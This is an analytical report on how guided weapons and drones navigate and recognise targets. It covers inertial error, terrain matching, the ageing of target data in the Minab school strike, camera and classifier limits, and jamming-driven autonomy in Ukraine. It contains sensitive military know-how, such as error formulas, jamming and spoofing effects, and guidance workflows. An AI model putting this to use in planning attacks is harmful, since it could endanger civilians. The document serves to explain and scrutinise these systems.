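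Suppose an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount *b*, which engineers call a bias. After a time *t*, the computer's estimate of speed is wrong by *bt*. The position error is the sum of all the speed errors up to then:

$$\Delta x = \int_0^t b\,s\,ds = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

An accelerometer bias of one thousandth of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, causes a position error of about 18 metres after one minute, 440 metres after five and 1.8 kilometres after ten. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers only 30 kilometres in ten minutes.

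The formula assumes that the weapon's starting position, speed and heading are known exactly, and that the only error is a constant bias in one instrument. Real biases vary with temperature and vibration. Gyroscopes also drift, which causes errors in the system's estimate of which way is down, so it measures part of gravity as sideways acceleration. Expensive instruments have much smaller biases than the one in this example.

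The formula also overstates the error on longer flights. It would give 64 kilometres after an hour, but a full inertial system calculates the direction of gravity from its estimated position, which pulls a horizontal error back towards zero. The error therefore oscillates with a period of about 84 minutes and peaks at nearly 13 kilometres for this bias. At ten minutes, this effect makes the error only about 5 per cent smaller than the formula gives.

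Shahed drones use inertial navigation for most of their flight, according to Thomas Withington of RUSI, quoted by AFP in The Standard's *Why Iranian drones are hard to stop*. They typically fix their position by satellite around take-off, then turn the receiver off because defenders are likely to be jamming satellite navigation around the target. They may switch it back on just before impact. Withington called the result "as accurate as it needs to be". The accuracy needed depends on the target, since a drone a kilometre off course can still hit a large city but would miss a particular power station.

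Defenders can exploit any remaining dependence on satellites, so a weapon with no operator can still be vulnerable to radio interference. They can jam the signals or use spoofing, which feeds the receiver false ones. If spoofing works, the drone flies off course and comes down somewhere its planners did not choose. The Standard reported that Ukraine stopped 4,652 attack drones with electronic warfare between mid-May and mid-July 2025 and shot down a little over 6,000.

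### Matching the ground to a stored map

The Gulf War Tomahawk corrected its inertial navigation errors by comparing the ground below with maps stored in its computer. For most of the flight, it compared terrain heights. Suppose the stored heights at 100-metre intervals along the route are 40, 42, 55, 71, 60 and 48 metres. According to its estimated position, the missile should pass over heights of 42, 55 and 71, but its instruments measure 55, 71 and 60. These measurements match the map one interval further along, so the missile is 100 metres ahead of its estimated position. Real systems compare many more points and also correct sideways errors.

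Near the target, where accuracy mattered more, an optical sensor scanned the ground. The computer reduced the picture to black and white and compared it with stored images of particular sites. Between matches, the missile returned to inertial navigation.

Each match resets the error, which then grows until the next match. With the bias used above and a match every two minutes, the error would grow by about 70 metres between matches, provided the computer corrects its speed estimate as well as its position. The error then depends much more on the longest gap between usable pieces of ground than on the length of the flight.

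Height measurements can't reliably locate a missile over flat ground, because a series such as 40, 40, 41, 40 and 40 fits almost anywhere on a plain. In 1991, this problem left planners with few routes across Iraq's desert, and because missiles kept arriving along the same ones, Iraqi defenders knew where to expect them. FAS notes that the contrast in a scene changes with the season and between day and night, so planners using pictures needed an image for the right conditions.

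The maps can be wrong or missing. In 1981, GAO's *Some Land Attack Cruise Missile Acquisition Programs Need To Be Slowed Down* reported errors in the terrain database. A year later, GAO's *Defense Plans To Deploy Some Cruise Missiles Before They Are Ready* warned that the Tomahawk would be unable to attack most potential targets in certain regions because nobody had prepared maps of them.

Satellite navigation removed much of this burden in the 1990s. The next version of the Tomahawk could approach from any direction and needed only one stored scene, near the target, for full accuracy. New planning software cut the time to prepare a mission by 90 per cent, according to Navy officials, and the simpler routes saved more time.

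Jamming has since made stored maps attractive again. Ukraine's defence ministry says that some of its drones find their position by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with satellite images loaded before launch, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. A cheap camera can now do part of what once required a costly missile and a national mapping agency. But fog or fresh snow can hide the ground features it relies on.

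### How information about the target ages

Good navigation takes a weapon to the right coordinates, but what is there may have changed. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs five hours to reach a target 900 kilometres away. A simple way to describe the risk is to assume that a change is equally likely at any moment. The chance that the scene is still as the planner last saw it is then

$$P = e^{-T/\tau}$$

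where *T* is the time since the last look and *τ* is a time constant, meaning the average wait before something changes. If *τ* is ten hours, the chance is about 61 per cent after five. A jet missile at 900 kilometres an hour would arrive after one hour, when the chance is still 90 per cent.

All the time constants here are invented for illustration, but they show how much depends on the kind of target:

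| Target | Assumed time constant | Unchanged after a 5-hour flight | Unchanged after 24 hours of planning and a 5-hour flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle park | 10 hours | 61% | 6% |
| Bridge | 50 years | more than 99.99% | more than 99.99% |

In the attack on the vehicle park, the vehicles may move at any time after someone last observes them, and planning takes up more of that time than the flight does. A force attacking vehicles this way therefore gains more from recent reconnaissance and fast planning than from a faster drone.

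The model is crude because vehicles tend to leave in groups, often at predictable hours, so the real chance that they are still there may stay high all night and fall sharply at dawn. The figure for the bridge is also misleading in one respect, since it covers only the structure. A bus can drive onto the bridge a minute before impact, and confidence in the coordinates doesn't reduce the risk to its passengers. Planners can reduce that risk by attacking when traffic is light, but they can't check whether a bus will be on the bridge at impact.

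### The school in Minab

Information about buildings normally goes out of date slowly, so it is easy to stop checking it. If a building's use changes with a time constant of 20 years, a ten-year-old record has a 61 per cent chance of still being correct, the same as the five-hour-old sighting of the vehicle park.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawks hit a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026) cites people briefed on the inquiry as saying that officers at US Central Command drew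 up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The change was visible from above. A fence went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and a football pitch. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show the school.

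Accounts differ on why nobody caught the mistake. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff expected Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. But three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The two accounts describe different failures and may concern different systems.

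Haste made either failure more dangerous. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and software cut hours of work on the target lists to minutes. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 buildings with year-old records and the same 20-year time constant, about 49 would have changed use, and someone would have to find them before launch. The Pentagon had cut most of the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, and none of those who remained reviewed the Minab site. By late September, the Pentagon had not released its investigation or publicly accepted responsibility.

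Nothing in these accounts suggests that the missiles missed their assigned coordinates. An abort command would probably not have saved the school, because the people running the strike believed it was a military building. Such a command helps only if someone discovers the planner's mistake in time, through a camera on the weapon, another aircraft or a colleague who has read the relevant file.

### A planned route as a backup

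Some drones use a planned route only if the operator's signal drops. The best-known case is Operation Spider's Web, in which Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) cites Ukrainian statements that the service's agents smuggled drones into Russia and trucked 117 of them close to the airfields, inside wooden containers with roofs that opened by remote control. Help Net Security's *Public mobile networks are being weaponized for combat drone operations* (2026) reported that the drones sent pictures and received instructions over Russian mobile phone networks.

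People did much of the flying in Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web. The Security Service of Ukraine said its best operators gathered at a control point to carry out the attack. The drones ran ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software that can follow waypoints by itself. Janes, a defence intelligence company, thinks the operators probably took manual control once the drones reached the airfields. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) credits ArduPilot with keeping drones on course when pilots temporarily lost the signal.

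The Security Service of Ukraine said in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that some drones lost their signal and switched to a pre-planned route "using AI". It said the warhead then went off automatically when the drone made contact with "a specific target". Janes quotes the last phrase as "a specifically designated target".

That wording doesn't specify whether a person or software chose the aircraft. If an officer assigned each drone a specific parked bomber, the drones that lost contact carried out a fixed-route attack like the one on the gun beside the barn. If the software searched for anything shaped like a bomber once the drone arrived, the software partly determined the target. Chatham House mentions reports that Ukraine had trained software on old Soviet aircraft in museums to find their weak spots. Such software could help a drone hit the right part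 of an aircraft that a person had chosen, or help it find an aircraft to attack. The security service didn't say how many drones switched over, so we can't tell how much the backup contributed.

Launching from trucks nearby also kept the flight short, which left little time for position error to build up or for the bombers to move. The results are disputed. The security service claimed hits on 41 aircraft, but Janes compared video with satellite images and counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The attack on a fifth base failed because munitions exploded on the way there.

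Ukraine's defence ministry describes a planned handover from operator to software in its newer drones, which attack up to 200 kilometres behind the front. An operator flies the first part, and onboard software takes over navigation and targeting once the drone reaches a designated grid square. The operator therefore chooses an area rather than a point, and the outcome depends on how well the software recognises what is there. A supplier can add this ability to an existing design. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes separate navigation and targeting modules that fit both small and long-range drones.

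### Long-range drones that acquired an operator

Russia has added operators to drones that used to fly alone. From late 2023, recovered long-range drones carried mobile phone modems, at first only to report their position so that the Russians could see where Ukraine had intercepted them. By early 2024, some had cameras that sent video over mobile networks, according to research by the telecoms company Enea, described by Help Net Security. After losing Starlink in February 2026, Russian forces turned to mesh radios, which pass a signal from one drone to the next. They had already tried these on Shaheds and Gerbera decoys, as UNN's *Russian forces are installing mesh modems on Molniya attack drones* reported that month.

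By autumn, operators were steering jet-powered drones over Kyiv. Russian footage released on 29 September shows one hitting a business centre. In the Kyiv Independent's *'Very difficult to defeat'*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian president, said a second drone circled above at nearly three kilometres, relaying the signal and filming the strike. The radio horizon from that height is about 230 kilometres away, so the relay can keep the operator in contact with the attacking drone throughout its dive.

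The operators use their live video to hunt civilian infrastructure in Kyiv, according to the Kyiv Independent. The video link can help an operator find buildings to destroy as well as allow them to spare one.

### What choosing the place in advance secures

A person chooses where a fixed-route weapon will strike. Lawyers and commanders can examine that choice before launch, investigators can trace it afterwards, and the software can't substitute a similar-looking target. This is true whether or not a particular definition counts the weapon as autonomous. It does depend on accurate navigation, because a drone that has drifted or followed a false signal may hit something nobody chose.

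Once the weapon is launched, the planner cannot call off the attack unless the weapon has a working link. The law of war requires attackers to cancel a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but a commander who learns this halfway through the flight may be unable to do so. This limitation matters less for a remote bridge at night than for a building in a town.

An attack on a vehicle park may fail because the vehicles have moved. If they move too often for even fresh reconnaissance and a fast strike to catch them, and jamming prevents an operator from guiding the weapon, a force that still wants to hit them has to let the weapon search for them when it arrives.

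## What onboard sensors and software can and cannot recognise

A weapon that searches for its target on arrival has to distinguish it from everything else in the area. A drone looking for a self-propelled gun near a barn will fly over tractors, sheds, parked cars and perhaps a combine harvester. Its chances of identifying the gun depend first on how much detail the camera records, and then on how well the software interprets that detail.

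### How much detail a camera needs

Engineers distinguish between detecting, recognising and identifying an object. Detecting it means noticing that something of interest is there. Recognising it means telling its class, such as a tank rather than a truck, and identifying it means telling which member of the class it is, such as a T-72 rather than a Leopard 2. In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, presented measurements of how much detail people needed for each task. His volunteers looked at scale models through image intensifiers. He measured detail as the number of cycles, or pairs of dark and light lines, that an observer could just tell apart across the width of the target.

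Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give his thresholds as 1.0 cycle for detection, 4.0 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. At each threshold, observers succeeded half the time. A digital camera needs at least two pixels to show one cycle, so the greatest range for each task is

$$R = \frac{w}{2N\theta}$$

where *w* is the width of the target, *N* is the number of cycles and *θ* is the angle that one pixel covers, in radians. If a camera 640 pixels wide has a 40-degree view, each pixel covers a sixteenth of a degree, or 0.00109 radians. For a vehicle 3 metres across, the formula gives these ranges:

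| Task | Cycles | Pixels across the vehicle | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1.0 | 2 | about 1,400 m |
| Recognise | 4.0 | 8 | about 340 m |
| Identify | 6.4 | 13 | about 215 m |

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 340 metres in 12 seconds and the last 215 metres in eight seconds. A lens with half the field of view would double all three ranges, but the drone would see a strip of ground half as wide and so take longer to search an area.

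A 50 per cent chance is a low standard for an attack. A later formula, which grew out of work that Johnson published with a colleague in 1974, gives the chance of success at other ranges:

$$P = \frac{x^E}{1 + x^E}, \qquad E = 2.7 + 0.7x$$

Here *x* is the number of cycles across the target divided by the number needed for a 50 per cent chance of recognition. The chance is about 94 per cent at half the recognition range, where *x* is 2, and about 11 per cent at twice the recognition range.

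These figures roughly match experience in Ukraine. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement in May 2025 that the cameras on first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot steers by live video, could not recognise targets at 500 metres. At that distance, the vehicle in the example would be five or six pixels wide.

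Johnson's criteria are based on tests of people. A modern classifier is a neural network, software that developers train on thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing rules by hand. With the same pixels, it may do better or worse than a person, because it can pick up patterns that a person would overlook but can also miss a vehicle that any person would notice. The criteria are therefore a better guide to how much information the weapon receives than to what its software will recognise.

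### Weather, smoke and motion

The ranges above assume clear air and a target that stands out. A thermal camera, which shows differences in heat, needs the vehicle to be warmer or colder than the ground behind it. The air weakens that difference with distance, as in the model in *Performance modeling of electro-optical devices for military target acquisition* (2019):

$$\Delta T_{\text{seen}} = \Delta T_{\text{actual}}\; e^{-\alpha R}$$

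The coefficient *α* describes how strongly the air absorbs and scatters the radiation. If a vehicle is 5 degrees warmer than its surroundings and *α* is 1 per kilometre, the apparent difference at a camera 340 metres away is 3.6 degrees. In dense fog, with *α* at 10 per kilometre, it is less than 0.2 degrees. Smoke has a similar effect, and a vehicle that has stood with its engine off all night may show little contrast even in clear air.

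Motion blurs the picture. If a drone turns at 30 degrees a second and each frame needs an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, every point smears across nearly ten pixels, which is more than the width of the vehicle at recognition range. In bright sunlight, an exposure of a thousandth of a second reduces the smear to half a pixel, so a drone that works well at noon may fail at dusk.

Bad weather can make software miss real targets or raise false alarms, and false alarms are usually worse in a weapon. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested detectors on pairs of synthetic scenes that differed only in weather. Snow and fog caused many more misses but hardly any extra false alarms, and rain reduced performance only moderately. The targets were drones, though, not ground vehicles. SIPRI's survey did find more false detections in bad weather, so developers can't assume that fog will only cause missed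 targets.

### Views from the air and small computers

Most publicly available detectors were trained on ground-level photographs. From the air, objects look smaller and have different outlines. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that one standard detector lost 30 per cent of its performance on aerial pictures of people and another lost 50 per cent on a set of drone images.

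*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of civilian detectors on military footage that could not have been in their training data. European researchers had filmed it at a French military site and in snow near Kongsberg in Norway, with trees and rain hiding some of the vehicles. The detectors only had to mark people and vehicles, without identifying the type. The best one approached an average precision of 30 per cent. This score depends on finding objects, marking their position accurately and avoiding false alarms, so it is not the percentage of objects found. Extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities improved results on aerial footage, but all the detectors still detected small objects in it poorly.

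Larger networks did better than smaller ones in these tests, but they need more computing power, memory and electricity, which is a problem for a cheap drone. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists all three as constraints on airborne systems. A slow computer also leaves gaps between results. If it takes a fifth of a second to process a picture, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour moves more than five metres before the next result. Designers can save time by shrinking the network or the picture, but a smaller picture has fewer pixels across the target.

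Faster chips will ease this limit. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian drone that reportedly carries an Nvidia Jetson, a small commercial computer made for processing images. But a better chip doesn't help much if the network was trained on unsuitable images.

### When the scene differs from the training pictures

A network can score well in tests by learning to recognise the background. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, examined this with radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. In one experiment he blanked out the vehicles before training and testing. On MSTAR, a network that saw only a narrow frame of ground still named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. MSTAR is a set of images of ten military vehicles that has been the main benchmark for more than 25 years. The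 ground around each vehicle looked so similar in its training and test images that the network could identify the vehicle from the ground alone.

Recognition was much less accurate when the scene changed. Using ATRNet-STAR, a newer image set covering 40 types of civilian vehicle, Shaya trained a network on images from sandstone and bare soil. It was right 96.8 per cent of the time on other images from those two places, but only 22.8 per cent of the time on images from a factory, a city and woodland. Showing the network only the vehicle, in both training and testing, raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background explains only a small part of the fall. A second network, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored even lower on the new scenes, at 16.8 per cent.

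A change in viewing angle was nearly as damaging. When trained on a single angle, the network was 83 to 89 per cent accurate at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. A drone that approaches from an unexpected height can cause this drop without the enemy doing anything.

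In another test, the training images covered the new angle for all but a few types of vehicle. The network identified those few correctly only 9.0 per cent of the time, and mostly mistook them for types it had been trained on at that angle. A weapon could make the same kind of error with a farm vehicle missing from its training images. Shaya's network had to choose one of 40 labels, whereas a weapon's software could have the option of answering "none of these". Somebody would still have to decide how close a match must be before the weapon attacks. His results come from a single-author preprint that used public data, and military networks with better image libraries may do better.

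Camouflage causes a smaller but still large fall in detection performance. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. On seven of the types, its average precision was 86.6 without camouflage and 56.8 with it. Foliage lowered precision more than netting did. The pictures were close-ups from ground level in which the vehicles mostly remained easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. It might have missed some of the vehicles in pictures taken from a drone at 340 metres.

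The same researchers then recovered nearly half of the loss without training the detector on any real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. They used image-generating software to paint foliage and netting onto the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9. Even crude black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6. Neither method made the detector noticeably worse on vehicles in the open. The test set had only 303 pictures, but the experiment shows that developers can loosen one of these limits with new training data alone.

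Developers have also had some success in adapting detectors to new regions. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used aerial pictures from places including New Zealand and Utah. They generated artificial pictures in the style of the new region, and detectors trained on these scored 4 to 23 per cent higher than detectors trained only on pictures from the old region. But they first needed real pictures from the new region, each labelled to show whether it contained a vehicle.

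Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, writes that Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on data from the war in Afghanistan. In 2022 it was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until the US military hurriedly collected new satellite images of the country and added them to the training data. An analyst who notices that the results look wrong can ask for new images, but a drone that has lost its link will attack using whatever training it had at launch.

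### Debris, puddles and moving trucks

In combat footage published in late January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locked onto an armoured vehicle, then diverted at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War cites the episode as one of several reported faults in the Lancet's automatic lock-on mode. The footage doesn't show the cause, but tracking software has a common weakness at close range. The target's appearance changes quickly as the weapon approaches, so the software has to keep updating its stored image of the target. If part of the background gets into that image, the software can lose track of the vehicle.

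The failure matters for terminal guidance in general, because the operator's choice of target determines what the weapon hits only while the tracker stays on that target. If the tracker switches from a tank to rubble, the munition is wasted, but on a crowded road it could switch to a bus and guide the weapon into it.

Operators quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* had similar complaints. Bohdan, a drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanised Brigade, said the software he had tested did not handle moving targets well, "like a vehicle driving through uneven terrain". Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in another brigade, said trees confused the software and it could mistake puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles. He found it most useful when the target was already burning. In one operation near Kharkiv, his team switched it on only after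 the first hit.

The same systems worked better in easier conditions. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, said software targeting worked best against fixed objects, such as radars and jamming stations, 40 to 120 kilometres away. Soldiers reported the best results on flat, open ground. Viktor Sakharchuk, whose company makes guidance software, blamed some of the failures on cheap kits that untrained units had set up badly. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but poor setup would explain some of the disappointing results just as well as weak recognition does.

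All these accounts date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have had time to improve their software since. The accounts also can't provide a failure rate, because soldiers remember dramatic mistakes and armies publish the footage that suits them.

### One target among 200 objects

Software that performs well in tests can still raise mostly false alarms when it searches an area with few targets. Suppose the district around the barn contains 200 objects of roughly the right size, and one of them is the gun. The software detects a real gun 95 per cent of the time and wrongly raises an alarm for 2 per cent of other objects. On average it will raise 0.95 correct alarms and 199 × 0.02 = 3.98 false ones, so about 19 per cent of its alarms will be real.

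In general, if a share *p* of the objects are targets, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The table keeps the detection rate at 95 per cent and changes the other two numbers:

| Objects searched, including one target | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
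|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 19% |
| 20 | 2% | 71% |
| 5 | 2% | 92% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 70% |
| 200 | 10% | 5% |

Cutting the search area to a tenth helps about as much as cutting the software's false-alarm rate to a tenth. A commander can shrink the area in a minute by drawing a smaller box on the map, while improving the software that much may take years. The last row shows what could happen if unfamiliar terrain raised the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent.

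An expendable drone may attack the first object that sets off an alarm. If it comes across the objects in random order, its chance of hitting the gun is about 23 per cent in the large area and 79 per cent in the small one. In the large area it nearly always attacks something, so it attacks the wrong object about three times in four.

A smaller search area helps only if the target is still inside it. If there is an even chance that the gun has driven out of the 20-object area, the share of alarms that are real falls from 71 to 55 per cent, because every alarm is false when the gun has gone. A force that relies on a small search area therefore needs a recent sighting, as it does for a fixed-route attack.

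Checking each object twice with the same sensor helps less than it would if the errors were independent, because a puddle that resembles a vehicle in one frame will probably resemble it in the next. With independent errors, two alarms in a row would be right 92 per cent of the time even among 200 objects. A second sensor that works differently is more useful, since a thermal camera is unlikely to show a puddle as a warm engine.

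With the same error rates, an operator who checks the alarms over a working link looks at about five pictures instead of 200 and, if the pictures are clear enough, dismisses the four that are wrong. Software that is useful to an operator may therefore be far too unreliable to fire by itself.

### What a sensor does not measure

Better equipment could fix several of these problems. More pixels extend the recognition range, and radar works in fog and darkness. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) combines measurements of heat, light at several wavelengths and how surfaces polarise that light, all of which depend partly on an object's material. Its 3,726 sets of images include metal and plastic tanks, so a weapon with such sensors might one day distinguish a real vehicle from a decoy.

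But recognising an object doesn't establish whether an attack on it would be lawful. Under the law of war, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Fighters who clearly express an intention to surrender, or whom wounds have put out of action, are protected. Civilians are protected unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. A camera records none of these things directly:

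| Question | What a sensor can record | What someone has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the crew surrendering? | Raised arms, a white cloth, an open hatch | Whether they intend to stop fighting |
| Is this person a civilian? | Clothing, movement, an object in the hands | Whether the person is taking part in the fighting |
| Is this building a military objective? | Its shape, its heat, the vehicles outside | Who uses it now, and for what |
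| Is the attack worth the risk to bystanders? | The target and people in the open nearby | The military advantage, and who may be indoors |

Sensors can still provide useful evidence. A software alert about the football pitch at the school in Minab might have prompted someone to check. Software could also learn to recognise raised arms, but a person with raised arms may be surrendering, waving to a colleague or reaching for a branch, and a crew may give up in a way that the training images do not include. The military value of a bridge depends on where the enemy intends to go next and on the commander's plan, neither of which a camera can show.

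Bode and Watts recommend that states prohibit such weapons from targeting people and limit them to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. The status of these objects seldom depends on context, unlike that of a house that soldiers are using. This restriction would remove many of the hardest judgements, but the weapon would still have to recognise when a tank's crew is climbing out to surrender or when a tank is parked beside a full bus.

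### Human operators on the same poor video

People make these judgements badly too. An operator looking at a vehicle eight pixels wide has only an even chance of recognising it by Johnson's measure. Observers also differ widely. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment in which individuals' scores for recognising letters and numbers on a screen ranged from 50 to 97 per cent. They complain that models of target detection still mostly ignored such differences more than four decades later.

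Time pressure makes this harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research, some of it on drivers, suggesting that people need at least three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. In the camera example, the operator has eight seconds from when she has a 50 per cent chance of identifying the vehicle until impact, and she needs some of that time to steer away.

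Software can also distort a person's judgement. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery whose operator had less than ten seconds to decide shot down a British Tornado jet. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate step by a person. Later, an officer ordered launchers back to ready status, apparently only as a precaution, and the system automatically engaged another friendly aircraft. People were in charge both times but had too little time or understanding to correct the system.

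Human operators can also make bad decisions, so the software's unreliability is not enough on its own to justify requiring one. A fair comparison would show trained operators and the software the same footage and count the missed targets and false alarms of each. The software may well do better on a clear picture of a familiar vehicle. But an operator can use information from outside the picture, such as a radio report that a family has returned to the farm. Other operators also won't automatically repeat her mistakes, whereas a thousand drones running the same software can all mistake the same kind of tractor for a gun.

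## How jamming in recent wars has led to more onboard autonomy

Since 2023, Ukraine and Russia have both equipped large numbers of drones with software that substitutes for a pilot, mainly because of jamming. The software performs worse than a pilot and can mistake puddles for vehicles. When jamming cuts the control link, drones crash or miss. A force can respond by protecting the link, with better radios or a fibre-optic cable, or by moving the operator's task onto the weapon.

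How much of the pilot's work has to move onboard depends largely on where the jammers are. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable vehicle or gun out to 200 or 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 7 to 11 seconds, so a pilot can mark the target from outside the jammer's range and leave only the final approach to software. Jammers along the front line can cut the link soon after launch, and the drone then has to navigate several kilometres on its own. If jamming covers the whole area and the targets move about, no one can mark a target for the drone, so it has to find one itself or cannot be used.

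### Better radios and a long cable

Manufacturers first responded to jamming by trying to protect the communications link. Skydio, a US manufacturer, had built its X2 drone to American military requirements dating from the early 2010s, when jamming was barely a concern. The X2 used fixed frequencies, and in 2022 Russian jamming shortened its range and broke its connections. Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine over the next two years while they developed a successor that could resist jamming.

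Another American company, Shield AI, sent a few V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft to Ukraine in the summer of 2024. The aircraft switched frequencies rapidly and used more powerful transmitters. In a later demonstration, one flew while seven jammers were operating. Ukrainian forces then sent a V-BAT 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. It had software for navigating without satellites, but it still needed a link to send the coordinates.

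Equipment of this kind makes sense on reusable aircraft, but first-person-view drones are cheap and usually fly once, so both armies looked for something simpler. From mid-2024 Russia used enough fibre-optic drones to cause Ukraine serious trouble. Developers on both sides were already working on target-following software, but the Institute for the Study of War thinks Russia also invested in cable to avoid waiting for that software to mature. By mid-2025 Ukraine was racing to match Russian production, and a Ukrainian company commander said his side was concentrating on fibre-optic drones.

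For about a year, under jamming as heavy as anywhere in the world, the more successful countermeasure kept a pilot watching live video until impact. This is the best evidence that jamming does not inevitably remove people from the attack.

An attack without soldiers on the ground isn't necessarily autonomous. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground vehicles and first-person-view drones and no infantry. People steered the machines remotely.

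### Terminal guidance becomes common

Work on terminal guidance had begun by mid-2023. Russia introduced it on the Lancet-3 loitering munition in the second half of that year, and Ukraine demonstrated its own drones with it in March 2024. Progress was slow. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian manufacturer blamed weak guidance algorithms. He also said that Russia had placed jammers along the front line and not just around targets, so pilots struggled to stay connected from launch, before their drones were close enough for terminal guidance to help.

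CSIS describes VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system that partly overcomes jamming. When the signal fades, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. The pilot then takes over again, finds and marks a target, and the drone flies the final approach by itself. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections during the approach.

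Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video of one such attack, which is public because Russian forces reportedly intercepted the drone's signal. The display shows a loss of signal several times early on. At 56 seconds, a menu appears for the operator to confirm a target. By 62 seconds, the message has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies at the locked point without further commands. The recording is unusually good evidence of which steps the operator and the drone each performed, since most claims about autonomous attacks lack comparable footage.

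In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with some form of AI, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it acquired that year. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its add-on module of camera, computer and software cost $50 to $100. By November 2025 Ukraine was using dozens of guidance systems, some of them on thousands of drones, according to the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025). A pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that without such guidance he could never have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

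Mex also said that his system has learned to recognise types of object such as cars and motorcycles. If he sets a point while approaching a car from two or three kilometres away, he said, the software adjusts to the car. This helps when a vehicle is only a few pixels wide. But if two cars are close together, the pilot's rough mark may not determine which one the drone hits, in which case the target is not fully "operator-marked".

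Axe, a journalist who covers the war, writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that large-scale use of terminal guidance on short-range quadcopters began in 2025. In spring 2026, fixed-wing drones with similar guidance began hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. Axe thinks terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem. He has good evidence of how widely the drones have spread, but weaker evidence of how often they hit.

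In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry tested drone guidance systems from seven companies. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* ("AI drones find and destroy targets themselves"; Шподарева, 2026) reported that six companies passed and received recommendations for purchase. Despite that headline, the ministry says a person still decides to strike.

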